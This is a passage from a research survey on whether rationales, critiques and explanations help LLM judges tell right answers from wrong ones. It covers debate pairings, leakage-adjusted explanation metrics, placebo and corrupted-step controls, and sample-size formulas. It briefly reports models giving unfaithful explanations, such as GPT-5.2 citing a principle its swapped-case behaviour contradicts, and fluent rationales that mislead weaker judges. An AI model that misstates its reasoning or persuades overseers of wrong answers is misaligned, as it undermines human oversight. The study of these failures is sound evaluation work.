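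Macro-F1 averages a judge's scores for identifying right answers and for identifying wrong ones. In the three successful pairings, the judges' acceptance of wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 points, while they rejected right answers about as often as before. This is the pattern of an informative rationale. The critics mostly erred by failing to object, so they seldom gave the judges a false reason to reject a right answer.

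The successful pairings differed from the others in two ways. The critic classified answers better than the judge did when judging alone, and the judge worked through the critic's claims for itself. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It treated the critique as testimony and summarised it. In the successful pairings, judges that saw a critique did their own checking in at least 91% of their correct verdicts. The two conditions were either both present or both absent in each of the five pairings, so the experiment cannot show whether one would be enough. In an updated account, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) add a mathematics test and describe the dividing line more simply as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

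A single critique produced the whole gain. Further rounds of rebuttal changed few verdicts and did not improve the score. This differs from Kenton's result with the weakened judge, perhaps because rebuttals help mainly by exposing bluffs. The critics here had not been trained against the judge, so their training gave them little incentive to bluff.

In the successful pairings, judges that read the critique scored within three points of the critic's own classifications, so a developer who trusted the critic could have used its verdicts without the judge. A separate judge makes sense when the critic might be mistaken or dishonest, but then the judge must be able to test the critic's claims. With programs and puzzles, the judge can do this by running through a failing input or comparing a rule with the examples. The judges in Carro's debates had no such way to check the obscure facts in dispute,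 and most of the model judges gained little or nothing.

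## Can an explanation's usefulness be read from its quality?

High ratings for an explanation's quality are weak evidence that it helps anyone decide correctly. Researchers often rely on such ratings, from people or language models, and the developer of a judge that cannot check a rationale's claims may also hope that well-written rationales are the helpful ones. Measuring how a reader's decisions change is more reliable, provided the measure rewards correct decisions and not just agreement with the explanation.

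### How researchers grade explanations

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes three qualities of explanations. An explanation is plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output, and useful if it helps someone achieve a goal, such as making a more accurate decision. Plausibility is the easiest to measure because raters need only the text, whereas measuring usefulness requires an experiment.

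In *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026), a study of misinformation, Qwen3-235B scores rationales from 1 to 5 for informativeness, readability and how far they mislead readers about the correct label. Only the last score depends on the correct answer. Other checks barely distinguish between rationales. For *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025), researchers asked GPT-4o whether 360 generated rationales were helpful for getting the correct answer. It labelled 359 helpful, and a person who reviewed the exception found that GPT-4o had misjudged it. The researchers take this as a sign of quality, but they included no rationales they knew to be bad, so a rater that approves everything would have given almost the same result.

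A rater who doesn't check the claims can respond only to features such as fluency, detail and a clear conclusion, which also make a text persuasive. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, found evidence of this in a tournament where people forecast political and economic events and explained their forecasts. Other forecasters used a checklist of sound forecasting habits to rate 5,190 of the explanations for usefulness, without seeing the accompanying forecasts. The average rating had a correlation of only 0.07 with the forecast's accuracy, but 0.62 with the explanation's length (the square root of its word count), which was itself almost unrelated to accuracy.

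The raters rightly tended to reward concrete facts and mark down gut feeling, but they gave such features the wrong weights. Karvetski and colleagues had a language model score 60 reasoning patterns and then fitted the weights to earlier outcomes. The resulting score correlated at 0.23 with accuracy, mostly because it identified poor forecasts. Human ratings also did better when averaged over each forecaster's explanations, correlating at 0.40 with the forecaster's overall accuracy. A rating may therefore be some guide to how accurate the writer is in general, even if it is a very weak guide to whether a particular answer is right.

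Ratings and usefulness sometimes agree. In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026), people gave higher helpfulness ratings to route explanations that led to shorter paths, perhaps because it is easy to imagine following directions. Useful explanations can also get low ratings. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), DeepSeek R1's reasoning chains were the most useful for training other models, but people rated them the hardest to follow.

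### Five tests of well-rated explanations

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether highly rated explanations improve decisions. A small statistical model forecast a French household's weekly electricity use for 60 weeks, and SHAP, a standard method, calculated how much each input had raised or lowered the forecast. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 turned these figures into explanations of up to 200 words. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, explanations by these two models had scored 4.29 and 4.66 out of 5. For the new experiments, the researchers used the same method and prompt and assumed the explanations would be of similar quality.

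GPT-4o and R1 also acted as the judges, which made 2,730 judgments and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They had five tasks:

1. Estimate the forecast's error by choosing one of four ranges: under 5%, 5–15%, 15–30%, or 30% and over.
2. Do the same with the real explanation, a placebo explanation written for another week, or none.
3. Predict whether the forecast will rise, fall or stay about the same when the three most influential inputs change.
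4. Study five past weeks with their true errors, with or without explanations, and then estimate the error for a new week that has no explanation.
5. Decide whether a forecast is reliable, when the researchers have corrupted the inputs for half of the forecasts.

The table gives the judges' accuracy on the first four tasks. The odds ratio is the odds of a correct judgment with the real explanation divided by the odds without it, so 1 means no difference.

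| Task | Without explanation | With explanation | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the error | 41.7% | 39.2% | 0.83 (0.47 to 1.48) |
| The same, in the placebo experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% | 1.24 (0.68 to 2.28) |
| Predicting the effect of a change | 53.3% | 57.9% | 1.37 (0.79 to 2.37) |
| Learning from past weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% | 1.86 (0.75 to 4.61) |

None of the differences is significant, but this does not show that the explanations had no effect. Accuracy was slightly higher with them in three of the four experiments, and the intervals are wide. On the third task, the interval runs from a fall of about six points to a rise of nearly 20. Lukassen and colleagues also tested for practical equivalence, which requires 95% of the probability to lie between odds ratios of 0.84 and 1.20. When they compared judges that had all the information on the first task with judges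 that had only the inputs and the forecast, only 35% of it fell in that range.

Some of the tasks may also have been too hard to show a benefit. The error was between 5% and 15% for 29 of the 60 forecasts. A judge that always chose that range would have scored 48.3%, more than the judges scored under any condition in the first two experiments. On the fourth task, the same fixed guess would have scored at least 44%.

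The explanations contained almost no new facts either, because the judges also had the figures behind them. This isolates the effect of the prose, but a paraphrase is unlikely to help a language model that can read the table of numbers itself. The people such explanations are meant for might gain more from them or be more easily misled. Lukassen and colleagues suspect the latter but tested only models.

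### The placebo and the corrupted inputs

In the placebo experiment, accuracy was 45.8% with the placebo, an explanation from another week. This was between the accuracy with no explanation and the accuracy with the real one. Average confidence was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.90 with the placebo and 3.95 with the real explanation. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence, whatever the text said.

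The results fit this conclusion but do not establish it. Only the real explanation significantly affected confidence (p = 0.002), although the placebo's effect came close to significance (p = 0.051). The two effects may still differ, even though the difference between them was not significant. In the first experiment, adding an explanation to the full set of figures did not significantly raise confidence. The accuracy differences are also too small to mean much, since judges with the same information and no explanation scored 41.7% in the first experiment and 45.0% in the second, a larger difference than the real explanation made.

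The wrong week's explanation did little harm in Lukassen's study, whereas mismatched text made the judges in Cai and colleagues' study much stricter. Lukassen's placebos all described the same household and forecasting model, so they may have been harder to recognise as mismatched.

The experiment with corrupted inputs produced the only significant effect on accuracy. The researchers made recent electricity use look too low in cold seasons and too high in warm ones. They then reran the forecasting model and had new explanations written from its output. A judge could have noticed that the figures were wrong for the season. The judges flagged 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without explanations and 15% with them. The explanations described the misleading figures accurately but did not indicate that anything was wrong with them.

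The judges also called more of the uncorrupted forecasts reliable, 98.3% with explanations against 95.0% without. These rates give a discriminability (d') of about 1.1 in both conditions, while the criterion (c) fell from about −1.1 without explanations to about −1.6 with them. The explanations therefore seem to have made already lenient judges more lenient, without making them worse at telling the two kinds of forecast apart. Anyone relying on the judges to catch bad forecasts would still miss many more of them with explanations than without.

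All of these results come from one household, one forecasting model and one way of corrupting the inputs. The label "reliable" is also loose, because it covered every forecast made from uncorrupted inputs, including one that was off by 80%.

### What does a rationale add beyond its conclusion?

Researchers can measure what changes when somebody reads an explanation, instead of rating its text. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines an explanation's value as how much it improves decisions. By that standard, a general statement of how often a system is right can be more useful than details of the case, if people can use it to decide when to rely on their own knowledge.

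A common measure of a rationale is how much better a reader can predict the answer after reading it. Label leakage can inflate this measure, because a rationale containing "the answer is B" makes the answer perfectly predictable without giving a reason. Researchers proposed three ways to address this problem between 2020 and 2024.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, train one model, the simulator, to predict another model's answers. An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator can predict the answer from it without seeing the question. Their score, LAS, is:

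LAS = ½ × (accuracy gain on leaking items + accuracy gain on non-leaking items)

Each gain is the simulator's accuracy with the question and explanation, minus its accuracy with the question alone. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy on those items from 60% to 100%, while accuracy on the other ten stays at 50%. The overall gain is 36 points, but LAS is ½ × (40 + 0) = 20. The adjustment reduces the reward for giving the answer away but doesn't eliminate that reward. LAS is also undefined if every explanation leaks, which is a practical problem because human explanations leaked about 85% of the time in one of the two datasets and 97% in the other.

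Hase and colleagues also collected human ratings of the explanations. The ratings did not follow LAS, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked its answer. The differences were small (3.21 against 3.02 out of 5 on one dataset), and good explanations tend to make their conclusion obvious. But a rater who rewards this cannot tell an explanation that gives a reason from one that only restates the answer.

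Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compare the rationale with a sentence that only restates the question and answer. For the question of where to keep mushrooms fresh, that sentence is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They call it a vacuous rationale, although unlike the vacuous text in Cai's experiments it states the answer. The score is:

REV = log p(answer | rationale and restatement) − log p(answer | restatement)

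Two separately trained models supply the probabilities. If the rationale raises the answer's probability from 60% to 90%, REV is ln(0.9 ÷ 0.6) = 0.41. A rationale that adds nothing scores about 0, and one that points to a different answer scores below 0. The method fails when the restatement completely reveals the answer, because the rationale then has nothing to add.

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, try to make the evaluating model ignore leaks:

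1. A small model learns to predict the answer from the rationale alone. The words it relies on most are probably leaks, since a model that small is unlikely to follow the reasoning.
2. Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer.
3. The evaluating model trains on all the versions, with a penalty that discourages it from using anything that changes between them.

RORA = average of [log p(answer | question and rationale) − log p(answer | question)]

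The first probability comes from the leak-resistant model and the second from a model that sees only the question. Jiang and colleagues compared the measures on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse:

| Rationale | RORA | REV | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.115 | −0.038 | 0.024 |
| Relevant facts and the answer | 0.119 | 0.145 | Undefined |
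| Restatement of question and answer | 0.043 | −0.005 | 0.131 |
| The answer alone | 0.038 | 0.147 | Undefined |
| GPT-4's rationale | 0.283 | −0.066 | 0.161 |

A good measure should give the first two rows similar scores and the next two rows scores near zero. Only RORA did so. Its score of 0.115 for the relevant facts is equivalent to raising a probability from 50% to about 56%, and GPT-4's score is equivalent to raising it to about 66%. REV did much better on multiple-choice questions, where a restatement reveals the answer less readily because the options differ from question to question.

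RORA also ranked the rationales of four language models in the same order as human raters did. These raters had a narrower task than usual, judging whether each rationale supported the answer and how much it added beyond a restatement. Even so, RORA's correlation with their ratings of individual rationales was only 0.36.

### Newer measures

LAS, REV and RORA all involve training evaluation models for each dataset. More recent measures use existing language models and reduce leakage by changing the task. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, give a predictor a question, a model's answer and a slightly different question, such as the same patient at another age. The predictor has to say how the model will answer the new question, with and without the model's explanation of its first answer. Restating the first answer is no help because the predictor already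 has it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

A rise from 80% to 85% therefore counts as 25%. Across 18 models, explanations scored 11% to 37%, but between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let four men die instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, contrary to that principle.

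The benefit may not carry over to other tasks. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), ordinary explanations from two Qwen models helped none of five predictors. Explanations from versions trained to explain themselves helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the trained models made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested reasoning chains by giving a weaker model the first part of a chain and letting it finish the problem. Their score, transfer utility, is the weaker model's average accuracy over many cut-off points. To check for leakage, they also counted only the parts of each chain before the correct answer first appeared, and the ranking of the models that wrote the chains stayed much the same.

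GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models but came 11th for transfer utility. This was only a tendency, since Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the four most accurate, came first. The scores of reward models, which developers train to rate responses, did not track transfer utility, which is another case where a quality score does not reflect usefulness. There was also some evidence that weak models are better at verifying chains with high transfer utility in mathematics and logic, though less so where the chain depends on facts.

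### Information about an answer and information about the truth

None of these measures directly tests whether an answer is correct, which is what a judge has to decide. REV's designers acknowledge that a rationale for a wrong answer can get a positive score if it supports the answer with new information, and invented facts can count as new information. Jiang and colleagues note that RORA does not check whether a rationale is factual, and they tested it on rationales for correct answers. Roytburg and colleagues used only chains that ended in the right answer, so their scores don't measure how a weaker model would respond to a convincing chain for a wrong answer.

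Suppose a model defends its answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, half of which it got wrong. Each rationale raises a reader's probability for the model's answer from 50% to 90%. If we score rationales by the change in the log probability of the model's own answer, each one scores ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5) = 0.59. If we use the correct answer instead, rationales for right answers still score 0.59, but those for wrong answers score ln(0.1 ÷ 0.5) = −1.61. The average is −0.51, so the reader would have done better to ignore the rationales. Scoring the correct answer, and including rationales for wrong answers, would adapt these measures to judges.

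Leakage matters less when a judge already has the answer, because restating the answer adds no information. It is a bigger concern when a judge ranks several options, as in the experiments with statements from R1's reasoning chains, because the judge could copy the writer's preference.

Predicting a model's behaviour is also different from finding the truth. If a model's diagnoses depend on an irrelevant detail, an explanation that reveals this dependence makes the model's behaviour easy to predict. The same explanation could help a judge reject the diagnosis, but only if the judge knows that the detail is irrelevant.

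### Can a judge tell which steps mattered?

A reasoning chain is better evidence than a justification written afterwards if its steps actually determined the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether a judge can recognise such steps from the text. They measured a step's importance by its "advantage":

advantage = probability of reaching the chain's final answer after the step − probability before it

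To estimate these probabilities, they had the model that wrote the chain continue from each point 50 times. They counted a step as consequential if they were 95% sure it changed the probability by more than ten percentage points. In one geometry problem, the model wondered whether it had made a mistake in the problem's setup, but this changed nothing. Later it wondered in similar words whether it had given a point the wrong coordinates. This led it to a sign error, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%.

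About 2% of the steps in the main test were consequential. Du and colleagues had four Qwen judges rate the steps, then measured how well the ratings ranked the consequential ones first, on a scale where a random order scores about 0.02 and a perfect order scores 1. Because the importance estimates are noisy, even ranking the steps by their true importance would score only about 0.5 to 0.6. The best judge scored about a ninth of that attainable level on problems like those used to train the specialised critics described below, and a sixth on a separate set.

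Training models specifically for the task helped, mainly with chains that ended in a wrong answer. The trained critics reached about half the attainable level on those chains in the first set of problems, but only 10% to 20% on chains that ended in a correct answer. This may be partly because wrong chains often change course at the final answer, which is an easy step to pick out.

The chains in this test came from a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and the largest judge had 32 billion, so stronger judges may do better. Importance in this sense also differs from validity. A step can be logically necessary and still have no advantage, because the model would have reached the same answer from any point in the chain. A judge might therefore find an invalid step without knowing which steps influenced the answer.

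It is harder for the judge to know whether the reasoning influenced the answer at all. Du and colleagues gave a small Qwen model 100 questions about who was in the wrong in everyday disputes. When the prompt didn't suggest an answer, 58% of the model's reasoning chains contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt did suggest one, the model nearly always agreed with it, and only 15% of the chains contained such a step.

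## Which control conditions separate information from persuasion?

A rationale gives the judge more text, perhaps some new facts, a restatement of the conclusion, and often a hint about who wrote it. Comparing verdicts with and without the rationale measures the combined effect. To separate these effects, researchers add control conditions in which the judge sees a version with only some of these features. One of the best-known controls, which comes from an experiment at a photocopier, is an explanation that adds no information.

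### Placebo explanations

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, studied 120 people about to use a copying machine in a university library. An experimenter asked each person to use the machine first, giving either no reason, a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"), which the researchers called "placebic". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

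| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% of 15 people | 24% of 25 |
| Empty | 93% of 15 | 24% of 25 |
| Real | 94% of 16 | 42% of 24 |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people often follow a script of agreeing to a request when given any reason, unless the request takes enough effort to make them think.

The evidence for this is thin. Andrew Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculated standard errors for the main comparisons. The empty reason raised agreement by 33 points for small favours, with a margin of error of about ±27, and by 12.5 points for all favours together, with a margin of about ±22. Folkes (1984), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, failed to reproduce the result in two experiments at copying machines. Folkes also found that fewer people agreed when the reason was "because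 I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so the content of the reason mattered.

The photocopier study also can't show whether an empty reason misleads anyone, because letting a stranger go first is neither correct nor incorrect. It is still useful for its comparison of no reason, an empty reason and a real one.

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) applied this design to software. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, used a mock nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother. One group saw empty explanations, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". Another saw real ones, such as a description of how the app would calculate calories and nutrients, and the third saw none. The first two groups reported similar trust in the app, and more than the third.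 When the app recommended a salad, which the mother disliked, four people in each of the first two groups chose it, and nobody in the third did.

Eiband and colleagues recommend a placebo as a baseline for future studies, since any explanation may raise trust. But their own placebo was not quite empty, because it also promised that the recommended meal would give "the best result", and some participants mentioned this when explaining their choice.

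Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, added a test of performance. They taught people two chess tactics with practice puzzles. After a wrong move, the computer recommended a better one, either with no explanation, an empty explanation or a useful one. The empty explanation, "This move is the most advantageous", told learners nothing new, because the computer had already recommended the move. The useful one, "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", named a tactic they could use again. Learners were about equally satisfied with both explanations, but only the useful ones improved their play in later puzzles. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), by the same researchers, used the same three groups in a task where people had to choose the best age to claim Social Security, and again warns against relying on satisfaction ratings.

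### Eleven controls

The table lists controls for an experiment on an LLM judge. "Real rationale" means the rationale under study, which argues for the answer. For a critique, the expected changes in acceptance are reversed.

| Control | What the judge sees | Rival explanation | Expected if the real rationale informs | Expected if it only persuades | What the control can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
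| No rationale | The question and answer | The judge would have given the same verdicts anyway | Adding the rationale helps the judge separate right answers from wrong ones | Adding it raises acceptance of both | Whether any other text would have had the same effect |
| Vacuous text | Text of equal length that says nothing about the item | Any explanation-shaped text changes verdicts | Only the real rationale improves judgement | Vacuous text may have the same effect, unless the judge needs specific claims to be persuaded | Whether specific claims are sound |
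| Mismatched rationale | A real rationale from another item | The judge responds to style and vocabulary | The improvement disappears | Acceptance stays high if the judge ignores the mismatch | Whether a rationale that fits the item is sound |
| Conclusion alone | The writer's verdict or ranking, without reasons | The judge copies the writer's opinion | Reasons help further, especially where the writer is wrong | The bare conclusion has the same effect | Which reasons helped |
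| Same writer for right and wrong answers | Equally fluent defences of both | Right answers come with better prose | Right answers gain more than wrong ones | Both gain about equally | How the judge handles natural rationales, in which fluency may be a real clue |
| Rationales for every option | A case of similar length for each option | The judge picks whichever option has support | The best option still gains | The options move closer together, or the best-written case wins | The value of a rationale that reflects the writer's own view |
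| Reworded version | The same claims in different words | Style changes the verdict | Verdicts stay the same | Verdicts change with the wording | Whether the claims are sound |
| Corrupted step | The same text with one decisive step made false | The judge doesn't check the reasoning | Acceptance falls | Acceptance hardly changes | Whether the judge would catch natural mistakes |
| Source hidden | The same text without its author's name or status | The judge defers to the source | The benefit remains | The effect shrinks | The influence of style that gives the source away |
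| Evidence removed | The rationale without the image, document or data | The judge relies on the text alone | Judgement gets worse, because the judge can no longer check the claims | Verdicts hardly change | How the judge weighs evidence it can see |
| Plain data | The rationale's facts as a list or table | The facts, not the prose, cause the change | The list helps about as much as the prose | The prose raises acceptance or confidence more than the list does | The value of arguments that don't reduce to data |

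Every condition should include both right and wrong answers. If a real rationale changes more verdicts than vacuous text does, its content matters, but that content could still be false. Specific, made-up details can persuade a judge that vague text would not.

### Making the controls clean

A control is most useful when it differs from the real rationale in only one respect, which is hard to arrange. The vacuous paragraph used by Cai and colleagues contained no information about the image, but it also differed from the plausible explanations in reading level. A standard readability formula rated it at final-year university level and the explanations at secondary-school level. It also ended by expressing only "moderate confidence". Hedging makes some judges stricter, so the wording may explain why this paragraph made judges slightly less willing to accept answers. A cleaner placebo would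 match the real rationale in confidence and reading level, and using several versions would keep the result from depending on a single paragraph.

Rewording a rationale can also change its content. Cai and colleagues meant their persuasive versions to keep the evidence in the original chains. A separate model estimated how strongly each text implied the answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.49 for the original chains and about 0.60 for the rewritten ones, so the rewriting had apparently made the support more explicit as well as more rhetorical. Experimenters should compare the claims in two versions one by one before treating them as equal in content.

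To corrupt a step, the experimenter needs an error that changes the argument but not how it sounds. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, planted such errors in answers, and their method would also work for rationales. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a correct explanation of three to five sentences, then one with a false fact, a reversed inference, an exaggerated claim or a missing qualification. A separate GPT-4o judge rated how subtle each flaw was, and GPT-4o rewrote the obvious ones up to three times. The researchers also made polished and padded versions. They counted a verdict as robust only if the judge chose the correct answer in both the plain and altered versions, because a judge that is consistently wrong also gives stable verdicts.

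On a set of harder items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate of the seven judges, at 89.7% overall, but it chose correctly in only 59.2% of the pairs with a missing qualification. Catching one kind of error therefore doesn't prove that a judge checks reasoning in general, so an experiment should plant several kinds.

The corrupted step in a rationale should be one that the conclusion depends on. The false sentences that Tu and colleagues added to reasoning chains don't qualify, because they were unrelated to the question. The experimenter also needs a harmless edit of similar size for comparison, since any edit may disturb a verdict. The result measures whether the judge reads the step. It doesn't measure whether the judge's verdicts are good, since a judge can notice a planted error and wrongly reject a right answer because of it.

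A condition that hides the source works best alongside conditions that label it correctly and incorrectly. In the experiment by Tapwal and colleagues, judges that favoured the first summary when it was labelled "LLM" still favoured the first summary after the researchers swapped the labels. Without the swapped condition, an experimenter would have mistaken this result for a preference for text labelled "LLM".

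Removing the evidence shows how much information a judge can get from the rationale alone. In Cai and colleagues' blank-image test, the gap between how often judges accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones was about the same with a justification as without one, so the judges learned almost nothing about correctness from the text. The real image widened the gap, but by less when the judges also saw a justification. If the justifications had helped the judges find the relevant details in the image, the image should have widened the gap by more.

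The plain-data control can change how a result is interpreted. In the first forecasting experiment by Lukassen and colleagues, judges' average confidence was 3.33 out of 5 when they saw only the inputs and the forecast. It was 3.81 when they also saw the calculated influence of each input and the forecasting model's error statistics, and 3.92 when they saw a written explanation of these figures as well. The explanation therefore added only 0.11 of the total 0.59 rise. Without the plain-data control, readers might have credited it with the whole rise.

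Giving the judge only the conclusion, without the rationale, matters most as a control in ranking tasks. In *Threading the Needle*, giving the small judges only DeepSeek R1's ranking would show how much of their gain came from copying it. When a judge assesses a single answer, the answer already states the conclusion, so the nearest equivalent is a note that the writer considers the answer correct.

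### Why do placebo results differ?

| Study | Placebo | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Langer and colleagues | Empty reason for a favour | More agreement to small favours, none to large ones |
| Eiband and colleagues | Empty explanations in an app | Trust similar to that with real explanations |
| Shymanski and colleagues | Empty praise for a chess move | Satisfaction similar to that with real explanations, but no improvement in play |
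| Cai and colleagues | Vacuous text | Judges slightly stricter |
| Cai and colleagues | Reasoning about another image | Judges much stricter |
| Lukassen and colleagues | Explanation of another week's forecast | Accuracy about the same, confidence slightly higher |

The studies in the last two rows measured different things. Cai's judges decided whether to accept somebody else's answer, and mismatched text led them to reject it. Lukassen's judges rated their confidence in their own estimate of a forecast's error, and mismatched text raised that confidence. These results are compatible because a judge can become stricter and more confident at the same time.

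The mismatch was also much easier to notice in Cai's study. Human raters gave the mismatched texts 1.9 out of 5 for how well they read as reasoning for the answer, compared with about 4.5 for plausible explanations. Lukassen's placebos differed from the real explanations mainly in their numbers, so a judge would have had to compare the numbers to notice the mismatch.

Another difference between the tasks was that Cai's mismatched text supported its own conclusion, such as an increase of about 0.5 percentage points, which a judge could take as a sign that the answer was wrong. Lukassen's explanations described what had influenced the forecast but didn't support any particular size of error, so even a judge that noticed the mismatch would have had little reason to choose a different range.

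Studies of people also suggest that a bad explanation can lower trust in an AI. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues found that fewer people followed an AI's predictions about Eurovision songs when given plausible but unfaithful explanations than when given none.

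None of this proves that Cai's judges rejected answers because they noticed the mismatch. An experimenter could test that by taking some rationales from closely related items and others from distant ones, then asking the judge in a separate run whether each rationale belongs to the item it is shown with. If noticing is the cause, judges should reject more answers when they recognise the mismatch. The stakes may also matter, as Langer's results for large favours suggest, but these studies of LLM judges did not vary them.

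### A model experiment

To test whether reasoning chains help judges assess answers to science questions, a researcher could collect questions with carefully checked reference answers, have at least two models answer them, and keep equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Natural mistakes are preferable to planted ones because they are the kind the judge will have to assess in actual use.

The items should not be selected from those the tested judges have already got wrong. Li and colleagues built one of their hard sets this way, which makes the selection circular, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro build another set without using the judges' mistakes. Each judge should also answer the questions itself, in separate runs, so the researcher knows which items it can solve.

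Running all eleven controls would be expensive. For this question, a good core set would be:

- no rationale
- the original reasoning chain
- vacuous text of the same length
- a chain from a closely related question
- the original chain with a decisive step corrupted
- the original chain with a harmless edit of similar size

If the chains contain facts the judge may not know, the researcher should add a plain list of those facts. Every judge should assess every item in every condition, in a new conversation each time so that one version can't affect the verdict on another. Judges should give graded verdicts instead of a yes or no.

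To compare fluent defences of right and wrong answers, the researcher also has at least two models justify every answer under the same instructions and word limit, and should check that the texts for right and wrong answers are equally readable. Lukassen and colleagues had GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 judge both their own explanations and each other's, which can test whether judges favour their own writing. Li and colleagues repeated part of their study with a different model planting the errors. The judges' scores changed, but their ranking stayed much the same for most kinds of error. Using one model to write the texts may therefore be enough to rank judges, but not to estimate their error rates.

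Each combination of judge, item and condition needs several runs, say three, and the main analysis should use the majority verdict. Repeating the no-rationale condition shows how many verdicts change by chance.

For every judge, writer and condition, the researcher reports acceptance of right and wrong answers separately, along with d' and c. The analysis must treat the item as the unit, because one unusually deceptive answer could mislead most of the judges at once. In Cai et al., 14 judges gave 1,344 verdicts on wrong answers in each single-version condition, but those verdicts covered only 96 different answers. Cai et al. and Li et al. use a bootstrap, which draws a new sample of items at random with replacement and recalculates the result from all the verdicts on those items. Li et al. do this 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Lukassen et al. instead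 use a regression that gives each item its own level of difficulty.

Both methods account for the limited number of items tested, but neither shows that the result would hold for other judges or writers, so the individual results matter.

### How many answers are enough?

The number depends on how often verdicts flip. Let a be the share of all wrong answers that the judge rejects without the rationale and accepts with it, and b the share that flips the other way. For a paired test at 5% significance with an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the number of wrong answers needed is approximately:

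n = [1.96 × √(a + b) + 0.84 × √(a + b − (a − b)²)]² ÷ (a − b)²

Suppose a is 15% and b is 5%, so that the rationale raises acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points. Then:

n = [1.96 × √0.20 + 0.84 × √0.19]² ÷ 0.10² = 1.243² ÷ 0.01 ≈ 155

In a sample of that size, the verdict would flip to "accept" on about 23 wrong answers and to "reject" on 8. An exact version of the test needs roughly ten more answers.

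| Situation | a | b | Wrong answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 15% | 5% | 155 |
| The same effect with more random flips | 20% | 10% | 233 |
| The same effect, corrected for ten comparisons | 15% | 5% | 263 |
| A much smaller effect | 8% | 5% | 1,130 |

Repeated runs are worthwhile because their majority verdict usually has fewer random flips than a single verdict. Choosing one main comparison in advance also helps, since testing ten requires a stricter threshold for each.

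Finding enough wrong answers can take far more questions than the table suggests. If a quarter of a model's answers are wrong, a researcher needs about 620 answers to get 155 wrong ones. On GSM8K, where Qwen3-8B answered 94% of questions correctly, the researcher would need almost 2,600.

The experiment needs a separate sample of right answers, and comparing the changes in the two groups takes more answers than detecting a change in each. Suppose there are 155 right and 155 wrong answers, and the rationale raises acceptance by 10 points in both groups, with the flip rates above. The difference between the two changes is zero, with a margin of error of about ±10 points. The researcher could show that the judge accepts more answers, but not whether acceptance rose noticeably more for right answers than for wrong ones. Narrowing the margin to ±5 points would take about 580 answers of each kind.

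### Reading mixed results

Different controls will often support different conclusions. A rationale may improve judgement compared with no rationale but not compared with vacuous text, as happened with GPT-5.6 Luna in Cai's experiment. Luna's d' rose by 0.22 with reasoning chains, slightly less than with vacuous text, so there is no sign that the content of the chains helped.

The judge may also become more accurate with the real rationale but fail to react when a decisive step is false. In that case it is probably using something other than the reasoning, perhaps how tidy the text looks. Tidiness can be real information, since weaker models' wrong solutions often contain visible contradictions. But the benefit may vanish when a stronger model writes the rationales, so the researcher should test the method with a stronger model before recommending it.

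If the bare conclusion helps the judge as much as the full rationale does, the useful part is the writer's opinion. Items where the writer is wrong will show whether the judge is only copying it.

An average effect near zero may hide opposite effects, since a rationale could help on items the judge can check and mislead it on the rest, or help some judges and harm others. The judge's answers from the earlier runs are a fair way to divide the items. Dividing them by the baseline no-rationale verdicts would be misleading, because some of those verdicts are flukes that will flip back in any condition.

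A non-significant result may mean that the effect is small or that the experiment was too imprecise to find it. An equivalence test like the one Lukassen and colleagues used can help distinguish the two. For a judge, researchers might treat a change of up to 5 points either way in the acceptance of wrong answers as too small to matter. An interval from −2 to +3 points would then mean that the rationale makes no practical difference to how many wrong answers the judge accepts. An interval from −2 to +12 would be consistent with both a negligible effect and a serious one.

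## How should a rationale be shown to a judge in practice?

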